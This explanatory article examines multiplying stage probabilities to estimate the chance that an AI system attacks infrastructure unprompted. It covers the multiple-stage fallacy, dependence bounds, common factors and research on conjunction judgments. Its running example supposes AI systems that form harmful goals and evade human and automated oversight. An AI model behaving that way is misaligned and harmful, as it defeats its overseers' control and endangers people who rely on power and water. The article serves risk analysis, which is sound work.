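# Multiplying stage probabilities to estimate the chance of an AI attack on infrastructure

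## How a chained estimate of an AI attack is built, and the charge that it runs low

An analyst makes a chained estimate of an event's probability by splitting the event into stages that must all occur and multiplying their probabilities. The method suits events too rare for an estimate based on past frequency. For example, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure at a nuclear plant down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

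No AI system has ever attacked power, water or other infrastructure on its own initiative and caused mass harm. One way to estimate the chance of such an attack is to multiply five probabilities: that the system has harmful goals, that it is capable of acting on them, that it has access to a target, that it gets past human oversight, and that the attack succeeds. Critics say this method gives estimates that are far too low, and they call the error the multiple-stage fallacy. The criticism matters in practice because multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a small one, and people find small probabilities reassuring.

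### What counts as an attack, and who starts it

The estimate depends heavily on how much damage the event must do. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) sets a low, checkable bar. A two-hour outage of critical infrastructure is enough to qualify, and that infrastructure includes energy, water, transport, telecommunications, finance, health care, food and emergency services. California's Senate Bill 53, a law for developers of the most advanced models, sets a higher bar. Jackson and colleagues give its threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

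In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, considers an even larger attack, one that costs $100 billion. It estimates that this would take a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A $10 billion attack looks qualitatively easier. A probability quoted without a threshold could refer to any of these events. Below, "infrastructure attack" means an intrusion into the computers that run one of the services on RAND's list, with consequences above the Californian threshold.

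The estimate also has to specify who starts the attack. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes, among the scenarios that worry experts, rogue systems that attack infrastructure at unprecedented scale while evading human oversight. That differs from a criminal or a state using AI as a tool. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes a related distinction between harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon and harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. The second category is broader than the event at issue here because it includes misuse.

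A simple rule is to call an attack AI-started if no person ordered the disruption, but some cases fit it poorly. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, describes a state that has already broken into systems critical to food and water supplies, loses control of its AI agent and accidentally triggers an outage. Nobody ordered the outage, so it counts as AI-started under the rule, even though people chose the network and broke into it.

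### Five stages that someone could check

A stage is useful only if two people who disagree about its probability could agree on what would settle the question. "The AI is misaligned" fails that test. The definitions below replace such phrases with events that leave evidence. The percentages are invented for a running example, which covers one AI system over one year, with at most one attempted attack.

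| Stage | What must happen | What would settle it | Invented probability, given all earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | The system settles on disrupting a service, though no person asked it to | Logs of its plans and actions | 10% | 10% |
| Capability | It can carry out every technical step against a target with normal defences | A full run on a cyber range, a simulated network for safe testing | 50% | 5% |
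| Access | It obtains a network route, credentials and enough computing time to reach a real target | Records of permissions and connections | 40% | 2% |
| Evading oversight | Neither a person nor a monitoring program stops it before the disruption begins | Alerts, interventions and shutdown records | 30% | 0.6% |
| Success | The disruption passes the harm threshold | Counts of deaths and losses | 30% | 0.18% |

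The first stage does not require malice. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, a system can cause harm without hatred or conscious intention when its decision criterion leaves out the damage to people. The system's behavior, capabilities and safeguards are what matter, so the table requires logs rather than a judgment about its motives.

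### The chain rule

The arithmetic rests on conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has occurred. By definition, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the same step with a third event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The same pattern extends to five stages, with each new factor conditional on all the stages before it. The rule is an identity, so it holds for any events, taken in any order, as long as the earlier stages have some chance of occurring together. The stages need not be independent, so the occurrence of one can change the probability of the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about its own, shorter chain from catastrophe to permanent loss.

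Of 10,000 systems that match the running example, about 1,000 form a harmful goal. Of those 1,000, 500 have the capability, 200 of the 500 get access, 60 of the 200 evade oversight, and 18 of the 60 cause mass harm. Eighteen in 10,000 is 0.18%. Each percentage applies only to the systems that passed the previous step, so the 30% that evade oversight are 30% of the 200 with access, not of all 10,000.

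Multiplying unconditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), gives the right answer only in special cases, such as when the stages are independent. Suppose a door has two locks, and half of all burglars have a master key that opens both while the other half can open neither. Each lock alone would stop half the burglars, so multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives a 25% chance of a break-in. The true chance is 50%, because any burglar who opens the first lock will also open the second.

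Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, which they consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. With five parameters, modelers would have to consider how the two parameters in each of ten pairs are related.

### Per attempt, per system or per year

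Readers can interpret the 0.18% figure only if the analyst says what it measures. In the running example, it is the probability per system per year. The analyst could use the same five percentages to report the risk per attempt, where an attempt is one try at an attack by one system. A system that tries has already formed the goal, so the first factor drops out and the other four multiply to 1.8%. This is ten times as high, even though the underlying estimates are the same.

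A yearly risk for the whole world combines many systems and many attempts. If each of 100 systems had a 0.18% chance of causing an attack with mass harm in a year, and the systems acted independently, the chance of at least one such attack would be 1 − (1 − 0.0018)^100, or about 16.5%. Independence is again an assumption, and a doubtful one for 100 copies of one model, which would tend to all have a harmful goal or all lack it.

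Risk modellers usually treat the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does as separate factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies them: Risk = N × P(success) × H. The result is expected harm, so it can exceed one and has a unit such as dollars per year. It can also grow a great deal while P(success) stays the same, because cheap AI systems make more attempts possible.

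### The charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, described the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post, prompted by the statistician Nate Silver's 2% forecast for Donald Trump's nomination. He defined it as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability, multiplying them, and ending up with a small final answer. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, adds that this method is suspect because a person can apply it to almost any proposition, including ones that turn out to be true. Yudkowsky listed three main errors, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

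**Estimators may not condition far enough on earlier stages.** The simplest form of this error is to multiply unconditional probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know not to do this make a subtler mistake. When they imagine that the early stages have occurred, they revise their beliefs much less than they would if they watched it happen. Kaufman's chained estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work drew an objection of this kind. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen properly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that if this did happen, there must be a reason for such an unlikely outcome, perhaps that cryonics had grown into a big and successful field, and then nearly all the later obstacles would shrink too.

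The same objection applies to the fourth stage of the AI chain. By then the system has formed a plan to do damage, has all the technical skills and has reached a real target. Such a system is far from typical, and the people who let it get that far may be worse than typical at supervision. The 30% in the table has to apply to that system and those people, so an analyst who pictures an average chatbot at an average company will set the number too low.

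**Shying away from high probabilities.** People tend to give middling probabilities, and someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to write 90% even where it is right. Five stages at 90% multiply to 59%, but if a cautious analyst writes 70% for each, the product is 17%. With ten stages, the products are 35% and 3%. Yudkowsky notes that a sceptic can therefore lower the answer just by listing more stages. No figure in the running example exceeds 50%, which is the pattern he warns about.

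Avoiding extreme figures can also make an estimate too high, which weakens this part of the charge. If the true probability of harmful goals were 1% and an analyst wrote 10% because 1% felt too confident, the final product would be ten times too high. Middling guesses make the final estimate too low only when the true conditional probabilities are mostly high.

**Ignoring alternative routes.** The product gives the probability that all the listed stages occur. The probability of the harm is larger whenever the harm can come about in another way:

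P(harm) = P(harm and all earlier stages) + P(harm with at least one earlier stage missing)

A chained estimate that omits the second term is a lower bound, because harm can occur without every stage. In Nakasone's scenario, the agent causes an outage without any harmful goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives an example without the access stage, in which a system with no direct connection to the outside world can still do harm through people who act on its output. The paper therefore objects to multiplying every risk factor together, since a zero for any one of them would make the whole risk zero.

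*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that adding up slightly inflated probabilities for many different routes automatically produces a large total. Simple addition is correct only if no two routes can occur together.

### Is it a fallacy?

Kaufman accepted much of the list but rejected the conclusion. He replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as he had stated in a footnote, and that he saw one main path to revival and no significant alternative. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted, and later corrected, an error in his first version, where the various categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure.

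His main defence is that businesses use the same multiplication to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and that in his experience it does much better than a single guess at the total. The comparison supports the method less than he suggests, because a business can measure what share of visitors passes each step, while nobody has measured how often an AI system with a harmful goal and access to a power company evades oversight.

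Yudkowsky's evidence is also thin. He had two examples, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's chain, and one surprising outcome does not prove that a low forecast was wrong. Commenters on the post complained that the word "fallacy" lets a critic dismiss any estimate with stages without finding the mistake. One comment quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled on Kaufman's Facebook page that the tournament's top forecasters used the technique all the time. Arbital also calls the fallacy "purported". The chain rule itself is beyond dispute, so the charge is an empirical claim that people usually put numbers into it that are too low, or usually leave out routes that matter.

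### The estimate nobody has published

That claim is hard to test for infrastructure attacks started by an AI system. As of late 2026, searches of the research literature and the web found no published estimate that multiplies all five stages for such an attack. The existing estimates cover only some of the stages or don't divide the attack into stages.

- **Totals without stages.** The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, from any mixture of misuse, misalignment and accident. In *GPT 2030 and catastrophic drives*, an older post, the author assigns between 3% and 20% to "something like" each of four scenarios being possible, one of them a cyberattack gone awry.
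- **Chains for human attackers.** GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* splits the risk into the capability of attackers, their willingness and the resulting damage. Its respondents estimated the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 on the condition that the capability was already widely available, so the figure starts partway along the chain. The attackers in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on a method for modelling cyber risk, range from hobbyists to top-priority state operations, all of them human.
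- **A single state-directed event.** Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative question gave a final 4% to a disruptive AI-enabled attack by a state actor in a G20 country before July 2026. It did not happen.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* comes closest in structure. Its formula for autonomous misalignment contains nearly the same factors as the five stages, but the paper attaches no numbers to them and states that its scores are not probabilities. Most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, as Jackson and colleagues observe. For ordinary cyberattacks, modellers can use a shared catalogue of attackers' steps, MITRE ATT&CK, but no equivalent exists for loss of control over an AI system.

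Some researchers doubt that the gap is worth filling this way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites literature arguing that classic probabilistic frameworks cannot apply to loss of control in complex systems. In the discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one participant guessed that asking experts directly for the probability of the outcome would work better than modelling the steps. In theory, this would avoid all three of Yudkowsky's errors. But two experts who answered 1% and 20% would have no way to tell whether they disagreed about the system's goals, its skills or the people watching it.

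## What probability theory says about dependent stages

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying stage probabilities cannot by itself make an estimate too low, however many stages there are. If the product is too low, at least one factor is too low or the estimate omits a route. Probability theory therefore does not support Yudkowsky's broad claim, quoted on Arbital, that staged estimates are "a doomed methodology" that people should not even try.

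Multiplying unconditional probabilities gave too low an answer for the burglars and the two locks, but it can also give too high an answer. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of reasoning errors, illustrates the mistake with cards. The chance of drawing an ace from a full deck is 1 in 13. Once an ace is drawn, three remain among 51 cards, so the chance of a second ace is 1 in 17, and the chance of both is 1 in 221. Multiplying 1/13 by itself gives 1 in 169, which is too high because drawing the first ace makes a second less likely.

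### Bounds from the separate probabilities alone

The percentages in the running example were conditional. Suppose an analyst had instead estimated each stage on its own, across all systems: 10% have harmful goals, 50% are capable, 40% can get access, 30% can evade oversight and 30% can do enough damage. For the later stages, these figures are the share of all systems that would succeed if they got that far. The five numbers are the same as before, but they no longer determine the chance of an attack.

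They do set limits on it. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the US, give the bounds that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935. For n stages with separate probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n stages) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

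The upper bound holds because the stages cannot all succeed more often than the least likely one does. The lower bound holds because stage i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the chance that at least one stage fails cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities. The chance that none fails is therefore at least one minus that sum, which rearranges to the formula.

In the running example, the five probabilities add up to 1.6. Subtracting 4 gives a negative number, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 10%. The chance of an attack is 10% if every system with a harmful goal would also pass the other four stages, and 0 if none of them is capable. The simple product, 0.18%, is one point in this range, and the upper bound is about 55 times as high.

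The bounds are much tighter when each stage is likely. Five stages at 90% each have a joint probability between 50% and 90%, whatever the dependence between them, and the simple product is 59%. Ignoring dependence can therefore cause the largest errors when the stages have low and middling probabilities, as in the running example.

An analyst who knows only whether the dependence is positive or negative can rule out all values on one side of the product. For two events, Ferson and colleagues show that the product is the lowest possible joint probability under positive dependence and the highest possible under negative dependence. The same holds for a longer chain if the dependence has the same direction at every link. Positive dependence at every link means that each stage is at least as likely given all the earlier stages as it is on its own, and negative dependence means that it is at most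 as likely. In the running example, positive dependence throughout gives a range of 0.18% to 10%, and negative dependence throughout gives 0 to 0.18%.

Ferson and colleagues give an engineering example in which the assumption about dependence greatly changes the answer. A pressure tank can rupture if the tank is defective, if a particular relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with any of three other parts. If all failures are independent, the chance of rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. The joint failure adds almost nothing to this, because multiplying its probabilities gives about 1.6 in 100 million. If nothing is known about the dependence, the joint failure could be as likely as 1 in 10,000, and the upper bound on the chance of rupture rises to 14 in 100,000. Assuming a weak correlation between the switch and the other parts barely changed the result.

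From this they conclude that the default should be to assume nothing about dependence, rather than to assume independence. This is sound advice for avoiding false precision, but in the running example it leaves a range of 0 to 10%, which is too wide for a regulator to judge whether the risk is negligible or alarming. Narrowing the range takes some knowledge of why the stages might succeed or fail together.

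### A common factor

One reason stages can be dependent is that the same ability helps at several of them, as when a system is good at both writing malware and evading detection. Ability is then a common factor, a hidden variable that shifts several stage probabilities at once.

Suppose that a quarter of systems are strong and the rest are weak, and that strong and weak systems are equally likely to have harmful goals. The invented figures below do not change the separate probability of any stage. The probability of capability, for example, is still 1/4 × 95% + 3/4 × 35% = 50%.

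| Stage | Strong systems | Weak systems | All systems | Given all earlier stages | Strong share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Capability | 95% | 35% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Access | 85% | 25% | 40% | 54% | 75% |
| Evading oversight | 75% | 15% | 30% | 60% | 94% |
| Success | 75% | 15% | 30% | 71% | 99% |

Within each group the stages are independent, so simple multiplication works there:

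Strong: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 4.54%

Weak: 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.02%

All systems: 1/4 × 4.54% + 3/4 × 0.02% = 1.15%

The joint probability of mass harm is 1.15% rather than 0.18%, more than six times as high. The same share of systems passes each stage as before, and only which systems pass has changed.

The last two columns show where the increase comes from. Each stage removes a larger share of the weak systems than of the strong ones. By the time a system has evaded oversight, the chance that it is strong has risen from 25% to 94%, and its chance of success is 71%, not 30%. Multiplying the figures in the "given all earlier stages" column gives 1.15% again, as the chain rule requires. An analyst who used 30% for the last stage would make the first error on Yudkowsky's list and understate that stage's probability by more than half.

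The correlations behind this result are modest. If each stage is scored 1 when a system would pass it and 0 when it would not, the pairwise correlations between capability, access, evasion and success are all between 0.28 and 0.32. Their effect grows with the number of stages. The joint probability of evasion and success is 1.75 times the simple product of their probabilities. Adding access raises this ratio to 3.4, and adding capability as well raises it to 6.4. This example supports Ferson and colleagues, who list the belief that small correlations can safely be ignored among the myths of risk analysis.

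How much the estimate rises depends on the gap between strong and weak systems. The table has a gap of 60 percentage points at each of the last four stages. If the gap were 30 points, with the same separate probabilities, the joint probability would be 0.36%, about twice the simple product. With the original 60-point gap, it would be 2.8% if strong systems also had harmful goals more often, say 25% of them against 5% of weak ones. A common factor can therefore make a simple product slightly or far too low, and the analyst needs evidence about the gap to know which.

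Such evidence can also remove the need for the correction. Ordinary multiplication would give a risk of 4.5% if tests established that a particular system was strong, and 0.02% if they established that it was weak. The 1.15% figure is for an analyst who does not know which kind of system it is. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of ways to get judgements about dependence from experts, also defines dependence relative to what a person knows. Two quantities are independent for a person if learning about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other, so someone with different knowledge may rightly disagree about whether they are independent.

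A common factor can therefore be any unknown fact that affects several stages, not just a trait of the system. For example, it may be unclear whether a new way of training models to accept oversight works. If it fails, harmful goals and evasion both become more likely. An expert's general outlook can similarly shift their estimates for several stages, which may be why reviewers of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's staged estimate of AI takeover gave correlated answers.

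### When dependence lowers the estimate

Common factors do not always help an attacker. A company may watch its strongest systems much more closely than its weak ones, and it may work harder to keep the strong ones from forming harmful goals.

Keep the same strong and weak systems, with the same figures for capability, access and success. Now let strong systems evade oversight only 10% of the time, against 36.7% for weak ones, and let 4% of strong systems have harmful goals, against 12% of weak ones. The separate probabilities are still 30% and 10%:

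Strong: 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.24%

Weak: 0.12 × 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.367 × 0.15 = 0.06%

All systems: 1/4 × 0.24% + 3/4 × 0.06% = 0.10%

The true probability is now a little over half the product of the separate probabilities, so an analyst who multiplied them would overstate the risk, even though capability, access and success still tend to occur together.

If only the difference in goals applied, the answer would be 0.47%. If only the difference in monitoring applied, it would be 0.19%, almost the same as the simple product, because the extra monitoring of strong systems happens to offset their advantage at the other stages. In that case, an analyst who assumed independence would get nearly the right answer by luck.

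The example assumes that more capable systems get caught more often than weaker ones. This is a strong assumption, because greater ability should make a system better at hiding what it does, and closer monitoring would have to outweigh that advantage. The arithmetic doesn't show whether any company's monitoring achieves this, but it does show that ignoring dependence doesn't always make a chained estimate too low.

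### Many systems and repeated attempts

So far the figures describe one system in one year. At 0.18% each, 100 independent systems gave a 16.5% chance of at least one attack with mass harm. At 1.15% each, the same formula gives:

1 − (1 − 0.0115)^100 = 69%

This calculation allows for a common factor within each system but assumes that the 100 systems are unrelated. Suppose instead that they are copies of one model, so that all are strong or all are weak, while each still has its own 10% chance of forming a harmful goal. The chance of at least one attack is then 99% if they are strong and about 2% if they are weak. Weighting these by 1/4 and 3/4 gives an overall chance of 26%.

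If the copies also share their goals, there is a 90% chance that none has a harmful goal and no attack happens by this route. In the remaining 10% of cases, at least one attack is almost certain if the copies are strong, and there is an 18% chance of one if they are weak. The overall chance of an attack is therefore only 3.8%.

Positive dependence raises the probability that all of several events occur and lowers the probability that at least one does. The first probability applies to the stages of one attack, and the second to a yearly risk across many systems. An analyst who assumes independence in both places therefore underestimates the first and overestimates the second. In this example, the resulting 16.5% is too low if the copies share only their strength and far too high if they share their goals too.

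The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 1.15%, or 1.15, in all three cases, so the lower probability does not mean less expected harm. When the systems share everything, the successful attacks are concentrated in the 2.5% of cases where the copies are both strong and harmful, and about 45 of the 100 would then succeed. For a power grid that can cope with one outage at a time, that may be the worst of the three situations, even though it has the lowest chance of at least one successful attack.

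The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts by a single system. Without the harmful-goals factor, each attempt has an average 11.5% chance of success. A system stays weak or strong from one attempt to the next. If nobody knows which it is, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 26%, barely above the 25% chance that it is strong. The chance would be 71% if the attempts were independent.

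Data on mathematical problems show the same effect on a larger scale. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts by the Pythia language models at 128 problems from MATH, a standard test set. On each problem, the results followed the formula for independent attempts used above, and the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased. Averaged over all the problems, that chance shrank much more slowly, because a small share of problems had such low success rates that they stayed unsolved through very many attempts. After enough attempts, those problems accounted for most of the average.

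If success rates varied across problems, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, ten attempts per problem would leave 1 in 11 problems unsolved. Applying the average rate of 50% to every problem would give an estimate of only 1 in 1,024.

A mathematical problem stays the same each time a model attempts it, but a failed attack can make the next attempt harder by alerting the defenders, or easier by teaching the attacker something. Such attempts would not be independent even if the system's strength were held constant.

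### The arithmetic of alternative routes

Ignoring dependence can raise or lower an estimate, but leaving out an alternative route can only lower it. One such route is an accidental outage like the one in Nakasone's scenario. Systems without harmful goals make up 90% of the total, so if 0.5% of them cause mass harm this way in a year, the route adds 0.45 percentage points. This raises the simple product from 0.18% to 0.63%, three and a half times as high, and the estimate that includes the common factor from 1.15% to 1.60%. The probabilities can simply be added because no system can both have and lack a harmful goal.

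Many routes overlap. A system might reach a power company through its network or by persuading an employee, and a strong system would be better at both. If the routes have probabilities of 1.15% and 0.5%, the chance that at least one leads to harm is between 1.15% and 1.65%. It is lowest if the employee route works only when the network route would have worked too, and highest if the two never work together. If the routes are independent, the chance is 1.64%, close to the maximum, because two unlikely events rarely coincide by chance.

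There is another way to judge how much a chain omits. By the definition of conditional probability:

P(harm) = P(harm with every listed stage) / P(every listed stage, given harm)

The denominator is the share of harmful outcomes that would pass through every listed stage. If that share is 80%, the full risk is a quarter higher than the product, and if it is half, the full risk is twice the product. The common factor raised the estimate from 0.18% to 1.15%. Missing routes would raise it as much only if about 84% of harmful outcomes came from attacks that skipped at least one listed stage.

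This test is useful because an analyst can apply it to each stage in turn. For cryonics, Kaufman put the chance of physical revival, the main alternative to scanning a frozen brain, below 0.1% because the chemicals used to protect the tissue are toxic. Leaving out such an unlikely route makes little difference to the estimate. For an infrastructure attack, the effect of leaving out other routes depends on how broadly the analyst defines the event. Accidental outages don't require an AI with harmful goals, so a chain that starts with the harmful-goals stage may miss a large part of the risk if they count, and much less if only deliberate attacks do.

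### Ways to model the dependence

An analyst who accepts that the stages are dependent still has to quantify that dependence. The methods below differ mainly in the inputs the analyst must supply.

| Method | Inputs for five yes-or-no stages | Result with the running example's separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds with no assumption | 5 separate probabilities | 0 to 10% |
| Chain rule | 5 conditional probabilities | 1.15% if the answers fully reflect the common factor |
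| Common factor with two levels | 11 probabilities | 1.15% |
| Normal copula | 5 separate probabilities and 10 correlations | About 1.0% with correlations of 0.5 among the last four stages |
| Bayesian network | Up to 31 probabilities | Depends on the diagram and its probabilities |

**Direct conditional estimates.** The chain rule needs the fewest numbers, but the later ones are hard to judge, as Kaufman conceded. Some evidence suggests that people find even simpler conditional questions difficult. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments that compared six ways of asking people how closely two variables are related. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate, and participants found it less difficult than the alternatives. According to training slides by Werner, Hanea and Morales, conditional probability was among the worst-performing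 formats in that research. A typical question in that format asks how likely one quantity is to be above its median, given that another is above its own. The last stage of the AI chain has four conditions instead of one.

These results favour correlations, though how far they apply to AI attacks is uncertain. Researchers can measure accuracy only where they know the right answer, and nobody knows how often harmful goals and hacking skill occur together in AI systems.

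An analyst can model the dependence between stages through a common factor, such as the strength of the AI system. With two levels of strength, the analyst estimates the share of systems that are strong and, for each stage, one probability of success for strong systems and another for weak ones. Werner and colleagues describe the general approach, in which an analyst introduces auxiliary variables that are easier to judge and derives the dependence between the original variables from them. This makes the questions more concrete. Testers can use a cyber range to examine how often a strong system gets past a particular monitoring program, but not how often a system gets past it given everything that has already happened. Reliability engineers use a simpler related method, the beta-factor model, which attributes a fixed share of failures to a shared cause.

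The weakness is the assumption that the stages are independent once a system's strength is known. If a careless operator gives systems too much access and also neglects alerts, access and evasion remain correlated even among equally strong systems. The estimate is then still too low unless the analyst adds the operator as another factor.

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram in which arrows run between variables, and each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The common-factor model is a small network with an arrow from strength to each of the five stages. An analyst can add a variable for close monitoring, with an arrow from strength to monitoring and another from monitoring to evasion. The network then needs 15 probabilities and can represent both the advantage strength gives a system and the closer monitoring it attracts.

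A five-stage network in which every earlier stage points to every later one needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 probabilities. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, note that the number of judgements can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why analysts look for arrows they can leave out. The chained estimate uses only five of the 31, one for each stage. The other 26 apply when an earlier stage has failed, so they matter only to an analyst who also wants to include alternative routes.

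A **copula** is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Clemen and Reilly recommend the normal copula because it needs only the separate distributions and a correlation for each pair of variables. For yes-or-no stages, each system can be modelled as having a score for every stage, drawn from correlated bell curves, and passing a stage if its score is above a threshold. If the scores for capability, access, evasion and success have correlations of 0.5 with one another and none with the score for harmful goals, the joint probability is about 1.0%. The model with two kinds of system gives 1.15%, so in this case it makes little difference whether ability comes in two levels or varies smoothly.

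The method is economical because it uses only pairs of stages, but pairs do not determine the probability of the whole chain. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, three events each have a probability of 50%: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these events are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5% for all three occurring together, but the true figure is 25%, because two heads always match. If the third event is instead that the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but the three events can never occur together. The normal copula supplies the information missing from the pairs by assuming a particular shape for the joint distribution, which the expert has no chance to approve or reject.

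Correlations between yes-or-no events are also easy to misread. If a system has a 10% chance of having harmful goals and a 50% chance of being capable, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.33, even if every system with harmful goals is capable. An expert who says 0.8 because the link seems strong has given an impossible answer. Even a possible answer can be ambiguous, because the coefficient measures different things in different formulas. Ferson and colleagues take two events with probabilities of 29% and 22%, which would occur together 6.4% of the time if independent. With a coefficient of 0.2, one standard formula gives a joint probability of 10.1% and another gives 7.0%.

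Clemen and Reilly suggest ways to ask about correlation without using the word. One is to ask how likely it is, for two men picked at random, that A is shorter than B if A weighs less. Doubling the probability and subtracting one gives the rank correlation, so an answer of 75% means a correlation of 0.5. The same kind of question works for AI systems. If A is worse than B at breaking into networks, how likely is it that A is also worse at avoiding detection? Testers could compare the answer with results from many models. Clemen and Reilly warn that such questions may be less useful for one-time events, and a first AI-started attack on infrastructure would be one. The questions are better suited to estimating how skills relate to each other than how skills relate to harmful goals.

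An estimate need not rely on one way of asking for a probability. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging a person's answers from several methods could improve accuracy. The chain rule also provides a check, because it holds for the stages in any order. In the common-factor example, half of all systems are capable and 53.5% of those can get access, so 26.75% can do both. Since 40% of all systems can get access, the probability that a system with access is capable must be 26.75 / 40, or about 67%. If an analyst gives the other three figures but puts this one at 50%, her estimates are inconsistent, and she is probably thinking about an average system again rather than one with access.

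## Experiments on how people judge chains of events

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people judge combined events. Their best-known finding is that people usually overestimate the probability of a chain of events. This seems to contradict the criticism that chained estimates are too low, but the people in those experiments judged the whole chain at once. An analyst who makes a chained estimate judges each stage separately and then multiplies the probabilities, which can produce an estimate that is too low.

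### Judging the whole chain at once

Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles in *On the subjective probability of compound events*. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) describe the choices in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In the first gamble, a player wins by drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. In the second, the bag is 90% red, and the player must draw red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time. A significant majority preferred the second gamble, although players win it only 48% of the time (0.9^7). People also preferred the first gamble to a third, in which the player wins by drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red. Players win the third gamble 52% of the time.

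The gambles' chances of winning differ by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the error but little about its size. Tversky and Kahneman explain both preferences by anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little. People start from the chance of success on a single draw and don't adjust far enough down from 90% or up from 10%.

The second error matters for a yearly risk that combines many attempts. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a nuclear reactor, which can malfunction if any one of its essential components fails. Anchoring would lead people to underestimate the risk of a malfunction.

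Seven identical draws are a very simple chain. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, considered sequences in which the chance of a correct choice can vary from stage to stage, as it would in an attack. Familiarity with the separate events does not seem to remove the error either. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people given more experience with the separate events made estimates for the combined events that tracked the true values more closely but were still too high.

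### When a detailed story seems more likely than its ending

People sometimes rate a combination as more likely than one of its parts, although it can't be. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people judge how well a description fits Linda rather than how many women it covers.

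The students may have understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When 60 students had to choose which statement to bet on, 56% made the same mistake. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it.

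Experts made the error too. In the same work, 103 internists ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of answers ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more likely than the untypical one alone. The wording doesn't explain this, because 60 of the 62 doctors asked said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

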